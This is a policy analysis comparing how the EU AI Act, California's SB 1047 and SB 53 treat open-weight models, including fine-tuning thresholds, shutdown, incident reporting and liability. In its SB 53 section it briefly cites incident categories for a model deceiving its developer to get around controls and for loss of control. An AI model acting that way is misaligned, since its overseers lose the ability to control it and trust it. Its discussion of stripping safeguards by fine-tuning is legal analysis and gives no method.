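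The effect of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on open-source image generators depends largely on which safeguards count as reasonable. Recital 12 lists measures that a developer can build in before release, such as cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse. It also lists abuse detection and prompt filters, which work poorly once people run the software themselves. When someone gets around the safeguards, the corrective measures must be reasonable for the system in question, "including its release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". This gives open-source developers some leeway in what they must do afterwards, but does not exempt them.

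The amendments also added "AI model" to the list of items whose suppliers need a written agreement under Article 25(4). The old text already implied that models were covered, since it excluded general-purpose models from the open-source exemption. Developers of published general-purpose models now have less room to argue that the duty never covered them.

### What a study of Hugging Face can show

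In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched public repositories on Hugging Face for the Act's name, abbreviation and number. They checked each repository's description page (called a card), discussions and change notes. The sample covered repositories created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine developers. It included about 3 million models, 1 million datasets and 1.5 million "Spaces", which are small applications and demonstrations.

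The search returned 3,332 records, and two people independently sorted all of them, agreeing on 96%. More than half were irrelevant or not in English. Many appeared only because the abbreviation "AIA" is also the code for a language called Arosi. That left 1,394 cards, 41 discussions and 132 change notes.

About one in 2,000 model cards mentioned the Act (1,012 of roughly 2 million). In 955 of these, the owner addressed compliance or responsibility, often in a sentence or two saying that the model complied or that users had to ensure their own compliance. Only nine cards argued that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. One owner relied on the figure of 10^23 operations as if the Act set it, but the figure comes from the Commission's guidelines and is only indicative.

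Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suspect that publishers say so little partly because they rely on the open-source exemption. They think many of those publishers would be mistaken to do so, and cite earlier research in which only 37.8% of models on Hugging Face declared a licence in machine-readable form. A model without a licence does not grant the four rights, so its developer can't use the exemption. However, they slightly overstate the exemption's conditions by including published information about training, which Article 53(2) does not require.

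The numbers do not show how many developers rely on the exemption. The study had no category for claiming it, and a developer can use it without mentioning the Act. A repository may also lack compliance information for reasons unrelated to the exemption. Many repositories on the site hold small models, converted copies or lightly fine-tuned versions, whose publishers probably have no duties under Article 53. Large companies may publish their copyright policies on their own websites. The study also excluded gated repositories, which require users to accept terms or share details before downloading. The Commission's rules on access and personal data matter most for these repositories.

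A better test would check whether developers of models trained with more than 10^23 operations and released under an MIT or Apache 2.0 licence have published a training summary and have a copyright policy. Exempt developers must still do both. The researchers propose looking for these documents in future work.

Only one discussion in the sample shows the Act affecting an open-weight release. The owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two image generators, said they had deprecated the models partly "to get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements for the EU AI Act". They also gave tidying up the product range as a reason.

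### Too easy to claim, or too hard to get?

Critics use the term "open-washing" for presenting a model as open while withholding much of what others would need to study or rebuild it. The Act's definition invites this criticism because it requires weights but not training data or training code. inno3's *Open Source and AI*, an analysis of the Act's effect on open source, finds that its wording reflects a narrow interpretation of open-source AI. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, set a higher standard for AI in October 2024, requiring the training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

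The guidelines address one form of open-washing: calling a model open source when its licence restricts who may use it. Meta can still market a Llama model as open source, but under the Commission's reading this doesn't earn it the exemption. The guidelines add little about withheld data and code. A developer can qualify by publishing weights under the MIT licence and describing the model's architecture and usage, while keeping its training methods secret. It must still publish the training summary, but the exemption frees it from giving the AI Office the documentation on training and testing, which covers what the release leaves out. Recital 102 justifies the exemption by the transparency of open models, but this justification is weak for training methods and test results.

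The opposite complaint is that a strict reading would exclude most open-weight models. The guidelines allow proportionate safety restrictions, user checks and optional paid services, but not user caps or separate commercial licences, which are the terms that large developers most want to keep. Whether "most" models are excluded depends on which ones are counted. The licences of Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K3, both from 2026, probably disqualify them, and the limited commercial terms of Meta's Muse Spark Open may disqualify it too. But four of the five well-known models from 2025 and early 2026 probably qualify.

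A developer that fails the test can still publish its model, but it has to write the technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative. Meta can easily do this work. It could be a burden for a university group that has released a general-purpose model for research use only, but the group can avoid it by switching to Apache 2.0 if it is willing to let companies use the model for free.

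## When fine-tuning makes someone else responsible

Size thresholds determine whether a law covers the developer who trains a model from scratch. Once that developer publishes the weights, other people can change them. A hospital group might fine-tune the model on medical notes, a rival laboratory might train it for another two months, and a stranger might remove its refusals and repost it. Each produces a new set of weights, so a law that imposes duties on "the developer" has to define who that is.

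A fine-tuning threshold assigns responsibility according to the amount of further training. Above the threshold, the modifier becomes responsible for the modified version, while the original developer remains responsible for the original. This avoids holding the original developer responsible for every later version, even where a stranger did most of the training. It also avoids treating any further training as creating a new model, which would mean that a university group that spends a few hundred dollars adapting a frontier model takes on duties meant for the company that built it.

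### SB 1047's changing threshold

SB 1047 had no such threshold at first. As Wiener introduced it on 7 February 2024, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) treated every copy of a model, modified or not, as a "derivative model", and excluded only an "entirely independently trained" model. The main safety duties fell on developers of covered models that were not derivatives. These developers also had to consider dangerous capabilities that would appear only after outside experts fine-tuned the model.

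This left the original developer responsible for the model and exempted those who modified it, however extensive their changes. A laboratory could have further trained someone else's covered model with ten times the original compute, and the result would still have been a derivative. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, describes a cruder loophole in which a developer could copy its own model onto other hardware and claim that the copy was an exempt derivative.

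Five rounds of Senate amendments did not change the exclusion. The 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) added a second exclusion, for models fine-tuned with more than 25% of the compute used to train the original. Modifiers could apply this rule only if they knew how much compute the original had used, so the June text also required developers to give them enough information to calculate it. But the bill did not make clear who was responsible for a model above the 25% threshold. Such a model was no longer a derivative, but it was a covered model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, and the bill did not specify whether the original training run counted towards those totals.

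The committee's amendments corrected this two weeks later by replacing the 25% share with a fixed threshold of 3×10^25 operations, which they also added to the definition of a covered model. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least that much compute created a new covered model and became its developer. Fine-tuning with less compute produced a "covered model derivative", for which the original developer remained responsible. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*, a record of the bill's progress, dates the amended version to 20 June. The next version, from 3 July, which the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) summarises, still had no cost test for fine-tuning.

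*SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, lists a "permanent fine-tuning threshold" of $10 million among the August changes meant to protect open source. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill. The fine-tuning threshold in the version that went to the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), requires both at least 3×10^25 operations and a cost above $10 million.

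| Version (2024) | Fine-tuning threshold | Effect of crossing it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | None | None: every modified copy is a derivative |
| 5 June | More than 25% of the original training compute | The new version is no longer a derivative |
| 20 June and 3 July | At least 3×10^25 operations | The modifier becomes the developer of a new covered model |
| Final text, after the August amendments | At least 3×10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million | The same |

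Changing the threshold from a share to a fixed number makes little difference for a model trained with just over 10^26 operations, where 3×10^25 is about 30% of the original compute. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, it is 3%. As models grew, the fixed number would have made modifiers responsible after much less additional training than the 25% rule, which would have helped original developers and hurt laboratories that do substantial work on someone else's weights.

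### What the $10 million test added

The bill pairs 10^26 operations with $100 million, or one dollar per 10^18 operations. Foley & Lardner also treated the two figures as roughly equivalent in 2024. At that price, reaching the compute threshold of 3×10^25 operations would have cost $30 million, three times the amount required by the new cost test, so the test would have made no difference at first.

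The bill paired $100 million with 10^26 operations. Its cost test for fine-tuning would have started to matter once computing cost a third as much, or about $33 million per 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.4×10^18 operations an hour, so these prices correspond to renting one for about $1.40 and 47 cents an hour, respectively.

Falling prices would have moved the threshold for new models too. The table uses the same price for the original developer and the modifier, and leaves out the bill's inflation adjustment.

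| Price of 10^26 operations | Compute at which a new model is covered | Compute at which a modifier takes over | Modifier's share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1×10^26 | 3×10^25 | 30% |
| $50 million | 2×10^26 | 3×10^25 | 15% |
| $33 million | 3×10^26 | 3×10^25 | 10% |
| $20 million | 5×10^26 | 5×10^25 | 10% |

The more immediate benefit to small modifiers was certainty. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that, from 2027, California's Government Operations Agency could have changed the compute figures but not the dollar figures. Even if the agency had cut the fine-tuning threshold to 10^23 operations, nobody who spent less than $10 million would have become a developer.

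A second August change concerned models fine-tuned by several parties in turn. According to Calvin, a person would have had obligations only after personally doing the entire threshold amount of fine-tuning. Suppose five companies in turn each add 10^25 operations of fine-tuning to an open model. None of them is a developer, but the final version has had 5×10^25 operations of fine-tuning, so it no longer counts as a derivative under the final text. It might even be a new covered model with no developer. Calvin expected ordinary common-law standards to stop companies from dividing up the work on purpose, but those standards would not help if the companies had never heard of each other.

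The final text also appears to contain a drafting mistake. It defines a fine-tuned derivative as a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million. Read literally, a version that cost $50,000 to fine-tune is neither a new covered model nor a derivative. The drafters probably carried over the cost condition from the definition of a covered model, where it protects small modifiers. In the definition of a derivative, it removes their work from the original developer's duties, at least where those duties depend on the word "derivative". The section-by-section summary describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model, which is probably what the drafters intended. The legal blog Inside Global Tech describes the clause as covering fine-tuning with *at least* 3×10^25 operations, the opposite of the enrolled wording.

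### The EU's one-third rule

According to the AI Act's recitals, people can fine-tune a general-purpose model into a new one, but the Act does not specify when that happens. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission took the view that a modifier becomes the provider (the Act's term for the responsible developer) only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats further training with more than a third of the original training compute as an indication of such a change.

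The guidelines justify a relative threshold on the grounds that training on the same amount of new data takes more compute on a model with more parameters, so a fixed number would treat equal modifications of small and large models differently. The EU's threshold can therefore be far lower than SB 1047's. Meta's 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 took about 7×10^23 operations to train, so a company modifying it would reach the one-third threshold at about 2.4×10^23. At a dollar per 10^18 operations, this costs about $240,000. That is still enough compute to train the model on some five trillion tokens, much more than most people mean by fine-tuning. The Commission expects few current modifications to qualify and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

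If a modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant size threshold. That is about 3.3×10^24 operations if the original is a systemic-risk model, and about 3.3×10^22 if it is not. These fallbacks can be strict. For example, outsiders can only guess at Kimi K3's training compute. On the earlier estimate of 2.2×10^25 operations, a third would be about 7×10^24. A modifier who cannot make any estimate faces a threshold less than half as high, or more than 200 times lower if Kimi K3 turns out not to be a systemic-risk model. A modifier can therefore face a stricter threshold because the original developer kept its compute secret, although the guidelines let developers estimate compute by any method they believe accurate to within 30%.

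Below the systemic-risk tier, the new provider's documentation has to cover only the modification, and its copyright policy and public training summary have to cover only the data it added. A provider outside the EU also needs a representative there. Since the modifier is now a provider, it should be able to use the open-source exemption if its own licence and publication meet the conditions.

The duties are much heavier if the original is a systemic-risk model. The Commission then presumes that the modified version is one too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the top tier's duties to assess and reduce risks. The Commission's rationale is that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would affect those risks.

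A modifier may also enter the top tier by building on a model that was below it. When a developer builds a new model from existing weights, the guidelines count the compute used to train those weights. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8×10^24 operations to train. A company that added another 4.5×10^24 would use well over one third of the original's compute, and the combined total would be just above 10^25. The company would probably have to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model, even though Moonshot never had to do so for the original.

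It is usually clear who modified an open-weight model, but less clear when a customer fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's API. The developer keeps the weights in that case, and the Commission treats control of the weights as an important factor in deciding who modified the model.

### SB 53's counting rule

The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) counts fine-tuning towards the 10^26 operations that make a model a frontier model, and sets no separate threshold for it. The total "shall include computing for the original training run" and for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

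Counting compute is simple when one company does all the training. If it trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and then adds 2×10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1×10^26 and the model counts as a frontier model. The company cannot stay under the threshold by treating the reinforcement learning as a separate project.

If a second company instead downloads the model and does the additional training, the new version again seems to be a frontier model, because the rule mentions the original training run without specifying whose it was. But the separate definition of a frontier developer covers a person who has trained a frontier model for which "the person has used, or intends to use," enough compute to meet the threshold. The second company used only 2×10^25 operations, and the first company's model never passed 10^26. On this reading, the new version is a frontier model with no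 frontier developer, and SB 53 requires no transparency report for it.

The same reading protects a small fine-tuner who starts from a model already above 10^26. *More on SB 53*, a critical newsletter post written before the law passed, reaches that conclusion and says companies that fine-tune someone else's model have no obligations. A commenter objected, quoting the counting rule and asking why the original training run would not count toward the fine-tuner's total too. If it did, anyone who made even a modest change to a frontier model could become a frontier developer.

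The newsletter's reading is stronger. The counting rule describes the model, while the definition of a frontier developer adds a condition about the person's own use of compute. That condition would have almost no effect if every modifier could count the original developer's training run as its own. The legislature also said in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. One more sentence in the law would have removed the doubt, but the current text gives the reader some support, because the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the "technical specifications" in the subdivision that contains the counting rule.

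If the newsletter is right, SB 53's fine-tuning threshold is effectively 10^26 operations of the modifier's own computing, more than three times the threshold in SB 1047. A bank with billions of dollars in revenue could therefore license or download a frontier model, customise it and remain outside the law. The newsletter predicts that large companies will commonly do this and that California will then try to regulate them too.

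### "Substantially modified" by whom?

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". *More on SB 53* points out that the clause does not specify who made the modifications. If a stranger substantially modifies an open-weight model, the original developer may never learn of it or may be unable to reach an anonymous uploader. The post argues that the law still appears to hold the original developer responsible and proposes a sentence to rule this out, which the enacted text does not include.

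The objection gives too little weight to the word "deploying". The duty arises when a frontier developer deploys a modified version, and the law defines deploying as making a model available to a third party. If someone in another country fine-tunes an open model and uploads the result, that person has made the new version available. The original developer made available only the version it released, and it already owed a report for that version.

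The original developer would have a new duty if it deployed an outsider's heavily modified version of its model. If Meta offered such a version of one of its frontier models through its own API, for example, it would need to publish a report. This is reasonable, since Meta would know about the changes and could test them first.

Some uncertainty remains for large frontier developers. Their safety frameworks must explain how they determine when their models "are substantially modified enough" to require new disclosures, and this passage also doesn't specify who must have made the modifications. But it lets each developer set the criteria, so a developer can write that only its own changes count. Smaller frontier developers have to interpret "substantially" without a framework.

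### One model and three fine-tunes

Suppose a company spends $200 million training an open-weight model with 2×10^26 operations. The model is in the EU's systemic-risk tier, would have been a covered model under SB 1047 and is a frontier model under SB 53. Three other companies download and fine-tune it by different amounts. The table uses SB 1047's implied price and the more likely reading of SB 53.

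| Further training | Cost | AI Act | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 operations | $10,000 | Modifier not responsible: 0.005% of the original | Modifier not responsible | Modifier not a frontier developer |
| 4×10^25 operations | $40 million | Modifier not responsible: 20% | Modifier becomes the developer | Modifier not a frontier developer |
| 7×10^25 operations | $70 million | Modifier becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model: 35% | Modifier becomes the developer | Modifier not a frontier developer |

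In the middle case, SB 1047's 25% rule of early June would have set the threshold for this model at 5×10^25 and left responsibility with the original developer. The $10 million test would also have left it there if computing had cost less than $25 million per 10^26 operations at the time of the fine-tuning. In the EU, the result changes if the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original compute, because the fallback threshold of 3.3×10^24 then applies and the modifier becomes a provider.

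Under the reader's interpretation of SB 53, all three companies could be frontier developers. Even the one that spent $10,000 would then have at least the lighter duties of a frontier developer, which seems far from what the legislature intended.

Few companies could make the two larger modifications. A modification of 4×10^25 operations takes slightly more compute than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B from scratch. Almost everyone who fine-tunes open-weight models makes modifications like the one in the first row, for which none of the three laws holds the modifier responsible.

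### Whether compute is the right measure

The Assembly committee doubted its own threshold. In its June 2024 analysis, it wrote that an original developer would have had to guarantee the model's safety against fine-tuning with up to nearly a third of the original compute, and added, "It is not clear that this is possible." The committee cited leaked specifications, which it warned may be unreliable, indicating that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. It compared this with OpenAI's guidance that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour at 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens by the committee's estimate. The original training used about 65 million times as much text.

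The comparison shows that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour with far less compute than the threshold. The change may only be in tone or format, so the comparison does not show that a few hundred thousand tokens can make a harmless model dangerous. Fine-tuning can add abilities that a model lacked, or it can bring out abilities that its developer had trained it not to use. Adding substantial new abilities usually takes a lot of data and compute, so a compute threshold is a reasonable guide to whether someone has done so. It is a poor guide to whether someone has brought out suppressed abilities, because removing a model's safeguards takes little compute.

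One argument for holding the original developer responsible for cheap modifications is that they may only expose what the model could already do. If a model can help with a cyberattack once its refusals are removed, that ability was already in the published weights, and the developer could have tested for it before release. SB 1047 relied on this reasoning. Its final text required developers to describe how their testing dealt with later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. But a developer of open weights cannot stop anyone from making those modifications. It can train the model on different data or keep the weights private, and open-weight developers objected to any rule that might leave them only the option of keeping the weights private. A high threshold for shifting responsibility to the modifier is therefore harsher on them when the law requires more care before release.

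Lawmakers could instead base responsibility on what a modification does. Someone who deliberately removed a model's safeguards would then be responsible for the result, however little the modification cost. The EU guidelines partly allow this, because the Commission's underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly, including in its systemic risk, and the use of one third of the compute is only an indication of that. Enforcement would be difficult, because a person who anonymously uploads a model without safeguards is unlikely to notify the Commission. Honest modifiers would have to test the model before and after every change to find out whether the law applied, and for a $10,000 project the tests could cost more than the training.

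Compute thresholds avoid that problem for modifiers, as they do for original developers. They also roughly track who can afford to comply, since a company that spends $30 million on further training can pay for safety tests. The thresholds therefore work well for sparing small modifiers, but they are much less reliable for identifying who made a model dangerous.

The committee expected evidence to show how much fine-tuning could make a safe model unsafe, so its amendments let a state body update the compute threshold from 2027. The August amendments kept that power but added a minimum of $10 million in fine-tuning spending. If $10,000 of fine-tuning had proved enough to make a safe model unsafe, only the legislature could have made the person who did it responsible as a developer.

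## Duties and liability after the weights are released

Few people who fine-tune an open-weight model train it enough to become responsible for the result. So the original developer is usually the only company with duties under a frontier AI law, even though it no longer controls the copies. Some of those duties continue after release, and the developer may also have to pay for harm that someone else causes with the model.

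In the EU, the AI Act's *Article 55* sets duties for developers of models in the systemic-risk tier, with no exception for open models. Developers must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, and assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release and use. They must also report serious incidents and keep the model and its hardware secure. Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns these provisions into detailed commitments. Developers can sign the Code to demonstrate compliance. Those who don't must show the Commission that they comply in some other adequate way.

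The table compares the duties for a model whose weights are public.

| Duty | AI Act, under the Code | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | No switch, but withdrawal or recall if risks become unacceptable | Only for copies the developer controls | None |
| Monitoring | Continuing, including through public sources | Yearly review of safeguards and an outside audit | None; large developers review their framework yearly |
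| Incident reports | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 72 hours, for copies the developer controls | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Security of the weights | Until publication | For copies the developer controls | For unreleased weights |
| Testing before release | Full risk assessment; no release unless risks are acceptable | Risk assessment; no release at unreasonable risk | Large developers follow the framework they wrote |

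### Shutdown

SB 1047's shutdown duty alarmed open-source developers. The duty, which an April 2024 analysis for the California Legislature calls a "kill switch", would have applied to developers who could not rule out dangerous capabilities before training. Developers cannot switch off downloaded copies, so if the duty had extended to those copies, they could have complied only by keeping the weights private.

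The bill's text of early June 2024 was meant to avoid this. It covered copies on machines that the original developer or a computing-cluster operator possessed or controlled, and it excluded models supplied under a licence that the licensor neither negotiated nor granted at its own discretion. The exclusion was probably meant for open licences, which anyone can accept without asking. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce called the exclusions hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient".

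The committee replaced the definition with a list of three things a developer had to be able to stop: the training of a covered model, a covered model, and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". The committee also defined an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the duty no longer applied to downloaded copies outside the developer's control. The second item had no such limit until the final bill, in which the California Legislature restricted it to covered models that a developer controls. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* states that developers do not have to be able to shut down released copies that other people use.

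Under the final bill, operators of very large computing clusters could still have stopped certain copies. They would have had to be able to shut down a customer's resources if the customer used enough computing to train a covered model. The provision would have covered clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A company running a downloaded model on a rented cluster of that size could have lost access to the cluster, but the provision would not have affected someone running the model on a few machines in an office.

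The *Code of Practice* does not require a kill switch either, but a developer that has signed it must restrict, withdraw or recall a model "as necessary" if the model's risks become unacceptable. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to request these steps under the AI Act and fine a developer that refuses. Even if an open-weight developer gets Hugging Face to remove every copy, people keep the files they have downloaded, and if the license is Apache 2.0, they also keep permission to use them. The Code does not explain what "recall" would mean in that case.

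### Monitoring and incident reports

Under the *Code of Practice*, a developer must keep gathering information about what its model can do and how people use it. Some of the suggested methods, such as analysing logs of inputs and outputs, need access to a server. With published weights, a developer can still search software repositories, known malware, forums and social media for signs of misuse, open an anonymous reporting channel, or collect reports of licence breaches. If the developer also sells access to the model through its own product, it must monitor that product.

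The developer must also give independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed as safe. Publishing the weights can count as giving access. But if the developer also has an internal version that was not trained to refuse requests, evaluators may need access to that version too, which the public download does not include.

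SB 1047's continuing duties were mostly yearly paperwork: a review of the safeguards, an outside audit and a signed statement of compliance. The developer also had to keep its safety protocol and test records while the model was publicly available and for five years afterward. The California Legislature did not specify whether a model remained available if only other people were still posting copies. If it did, a developer of open weights might never have been allowed to discard the records.

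Incident reporting is harder for a developer that cannot see how people use its model. The Code's deadlines depend on the harm:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights

The reporting deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved, even if that involvement was indirect. The developer has to look for incidents in media and police reports, research papers and incident databases, and tell users where they can report them. A full report analyses the root cause, including the inputs that led to the harm. When a stranger runs a copy of the model, the developer will often not have those inputs, but the *Code of Practice* lets developers report to the best of their knowledge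 and record what they do not yet know.

SB 1047's 72-hour reporting deadline was shorter than most of these, and it could apply to incidents that caused no harm, such as a theft of weights that clearly increased the risk of critical harm. But the duty covered only incidents affecting the covered model itself or derivatives under the developer's control. Since the bill treated even an exact copy as a derivative, the developer would probably not have had to report an attack that used someone else's downloaded copy.

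SB 53 applies the same reporting rules to open and closed models, but those rules fit closed models better. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident. One is unauthorised access to, or modification or theft of, a model's weights that results in death or injury. This hardly applies to a model under the MIT licence, which authorises everyone to copy and modify it. Another involves a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, which would normally happen on the developer's systems.

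The other two kinds of incident can involve someone else's copy of the model: loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". The second requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. It includes harm that the developer materially contributed to by deploying a model, and publishing weights counts as deployment. SB 53 requires the developer to report incidents it discovers, but not to search for them. Members of the public can also report incidents to the state, which is useful when an outside researcher is the first to notice a dangerous copy.

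### Weight security and testing before release

Protecting weights from theft is pointless once anyone can download them, and each law reflects this. SB 1047 required protection against sophisticated attackers, but only for the model and derivatives the developer controlled. SB 53 covers only "unreleased" weights. The AI Act is less explicit. Its Recital 115 calls for protection throughout a model's life "if appropriate", including against accidental leaks and unauthorised releases, but the Code ends the duty when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

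The *Code of Practice* also exempts any model less capable than at least one publicly downloadable model, presumably because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. A powerful open release can therefore relieve closed competitors of security work on their weaker models.

Testing before release is the most demanding duty for open-weight developers. The Code requires safeguards that suit the way the developer releases the model and can withstand attempts to remove them, including by fine-tuning. An open-weight developer cannot rely on refusals or filters, because users can remove them or leave them out. It can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, or watch how people use the model through an API before publishing the weights. Mistral offered Large 4 through an API three weeks before publishing its weights, which resembles the second approach,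 though it may have had commercial reasons too.

A developer that has signed the Code may release a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, with a safety margin that accounts for people disabling the safeguards. It must also report to the AI Office how the risks with the safeguards in place compare with the risks when the model's full capabilities are drawn out. A model could therefore be acceptable behind an API but not as a download. It is hard to predict how often this will happen, because each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and has to justify them to the AI Office.

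SB 1047 would have required developers to test for later modifications and to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. SB 53 is more permissive. It requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, applies mitigations and reviews them before deployment, but it sets no level of risk at which the developer must keep a model private. It also doesn't expressly require the framework to address fine-tuning by third parties. An open-weight developer that left this out would be ignoring the most obvious way around its safeguards, but that alone would probably not violate SB 53.

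### SB 1047's duty of care

Beyond testing and reporting, SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care to implement safeguards that would prevent a covered model and its derivatives from "causing or materially enabling" critical harm. It also barred them from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable such harm.

Until August 2024, the bill required "reasonable assurance" instead of reasonable care. Reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence law, is the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. In his account of the amendments, Calvin explains that models can behave unexpectedly and that developers cannot foresee every harm. The change was an improvement for open-weight developers because they would be judged on their own conduct instead of having to give assurances about outcomes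 that depend partly on strangers.

The final bill listed four considerations for judging a developer's care: the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how it compared on both counts with developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it investigated the risks. The comparison might have hurt open-weight developers such as Meta, whose closest peers in 2024 were mostly closed companies that could monitor users and withdraw access. A court could have decided that Meta needed stronger precautions before release because it could take fewer afterwards, or that each company only had to do what was reasonable for its way of releasing models.

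The wording of the release ban also changed. In early June, the bill required developers to "refrain" from releasing a model at unreasonable risk, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection worried that this might only require them to try. The replacement wording banned release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model "can" cause or enable critical harm. The final text uses "will cause or materially enable" instead. A model "can" enable an attack if it has the necessary abilities, but to decide whether it "will", a court would also have to consider how likely anyone is to use them. The final wording therefore gives developers more room to publish capable models.

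The bill's original definition of critical harm excluded any harm that would not have been significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. The committee found this exclusion too broad, since it might cover stabbings by an autonomous robot whose creator could have used a knife instead. The committee narrowed the exclusion to harm from publicly accessible information. In August, the legislature narrowed it again, to information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person". In Calvin's example, a model combines obscure virology papers into instructions for a biological weapon. The harm would count even if the papers were public, because an ordinary person could not have put them together.

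The information also had to be available from a source other than a covered model or its derivatives. Meta could not have defended a release by showing that a rival's covered model already gave the same instructions, but it could have pointed to a smaller model that the bill did not cover. SB 53's exclusion is stricter because it requires the information to be available in substantially similar form from a source other than *any* foundation model, so a developer cannot point to a small one.

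The August amendments added an exclusion that mattered more for modified models. Under it, harm could count as critical harm only if the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model caused or materially enabled it. According to Calvin, a developer would not be liable if a malicious person could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would ask whether the harm would have happened anyway.

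### What the Attorney General could do

Only California's Attorney General could have enforced these duties in court. The penalty would have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For the cheapest covered model, at just over $100 million, the maximums would have been about $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also have sought damages, punitive damages and a court order to stop a violation.

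Earlier versions of the bill allowed penalties for violations that had not harmed anyone. The August amendments limited penalties to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. For court orders, however, the final text dropped the requirement of harm or imminent risk and left judges to apply California's ordinary rules. Calvin notes that those rules already require a threat of irreparable injury.

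If a developer had skipped the required tests, the Attorney General could have asked a judge to block the release of the weights. After the release, a court order could only have stopped the developer from distributing more copies, and the developer would have faced no penalty until the model caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The August limit therefore made it especially important to catch violations early for open weights. The developer had to send the Attorney General its safety protocol before training, but it could submit its statement of compliance for a new model up to 30 days after release.

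Open licences normally disclaim liability, and a developer might have tried to use one to make users accept responsibility for any harm. The final California bill would have voided terms that waived liability for violating it or shifted that liability to users in exchange for access. A developer could still have sued an attacker for its losses, but it could not have used a licence to avoid enforcement by the Attorney General.

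### A stranger causes $500 million of damage

In an extension of the earlier fine-tuning example, the developer releases its $200 million open-weight model under Apache 2.0. A stranger spends $10,000 fine-tuning it to remove the refusals, then directs it in a cyberattack that damages a regional electricity grid. The attack causes $500 million in damage but no deaths.

SB 1047 set the damage threshold at $500 million, adjusted for inflation from 2026, so the damage from an attack late that year might fall slightly short. The bill also required that the model conduct the attack or give "precise instructions" for it. If the model only helped the stranger fix bugs in ordinary code, the Attorney General might have had to rely on the bill's vaguer category of comparable harms.

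The stranger did far too little training to become the model's developer, so the original developer remains responsible. The drafting mistake in the definition of a derivative might exclude this cheap modification, but the Attorney General could argue that the model as released materially enabled the attack. The developer would reply that the stranger could have done the same with another free model. The bill does not resolve that argument, because it disregards other covered models when deciding whether information is public but has no such rule for deciding whether a release enabled an attack.

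The result then depends on what the developer did before release:

- *It tested versions with the refusals removed and found little ability to attack infrastructure.* If the tests were good, it probably took reasonable care and owes nothing under the bill, even though the attack happened.
- *It tested only the version that refused.* This probably violates the duty of care, because the bill specifically required developers to consider the removal of safeguards.
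- *It found the ability and published anyway.* This is the clearest violation, unless the developer had good reason to think that serious misuse was unlikely or that the model added little to what attackers could already do.

In the last two cases, the maximum penalty for a first violation is $20 million, or 4% of the damage. The developer's larger risk is damages, which could approach the full $500 million, plus punitive damages. The stranger is also liable but is unlikely to have that much money.

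The damage is half the $1 billion needed for a catastrophic risk under SB 53. Even if the damage were twice as large, the attack might still not qualify, because the law's cyberattack category requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight, and here the stranger directed it. The developer probably does not have to report the attack.

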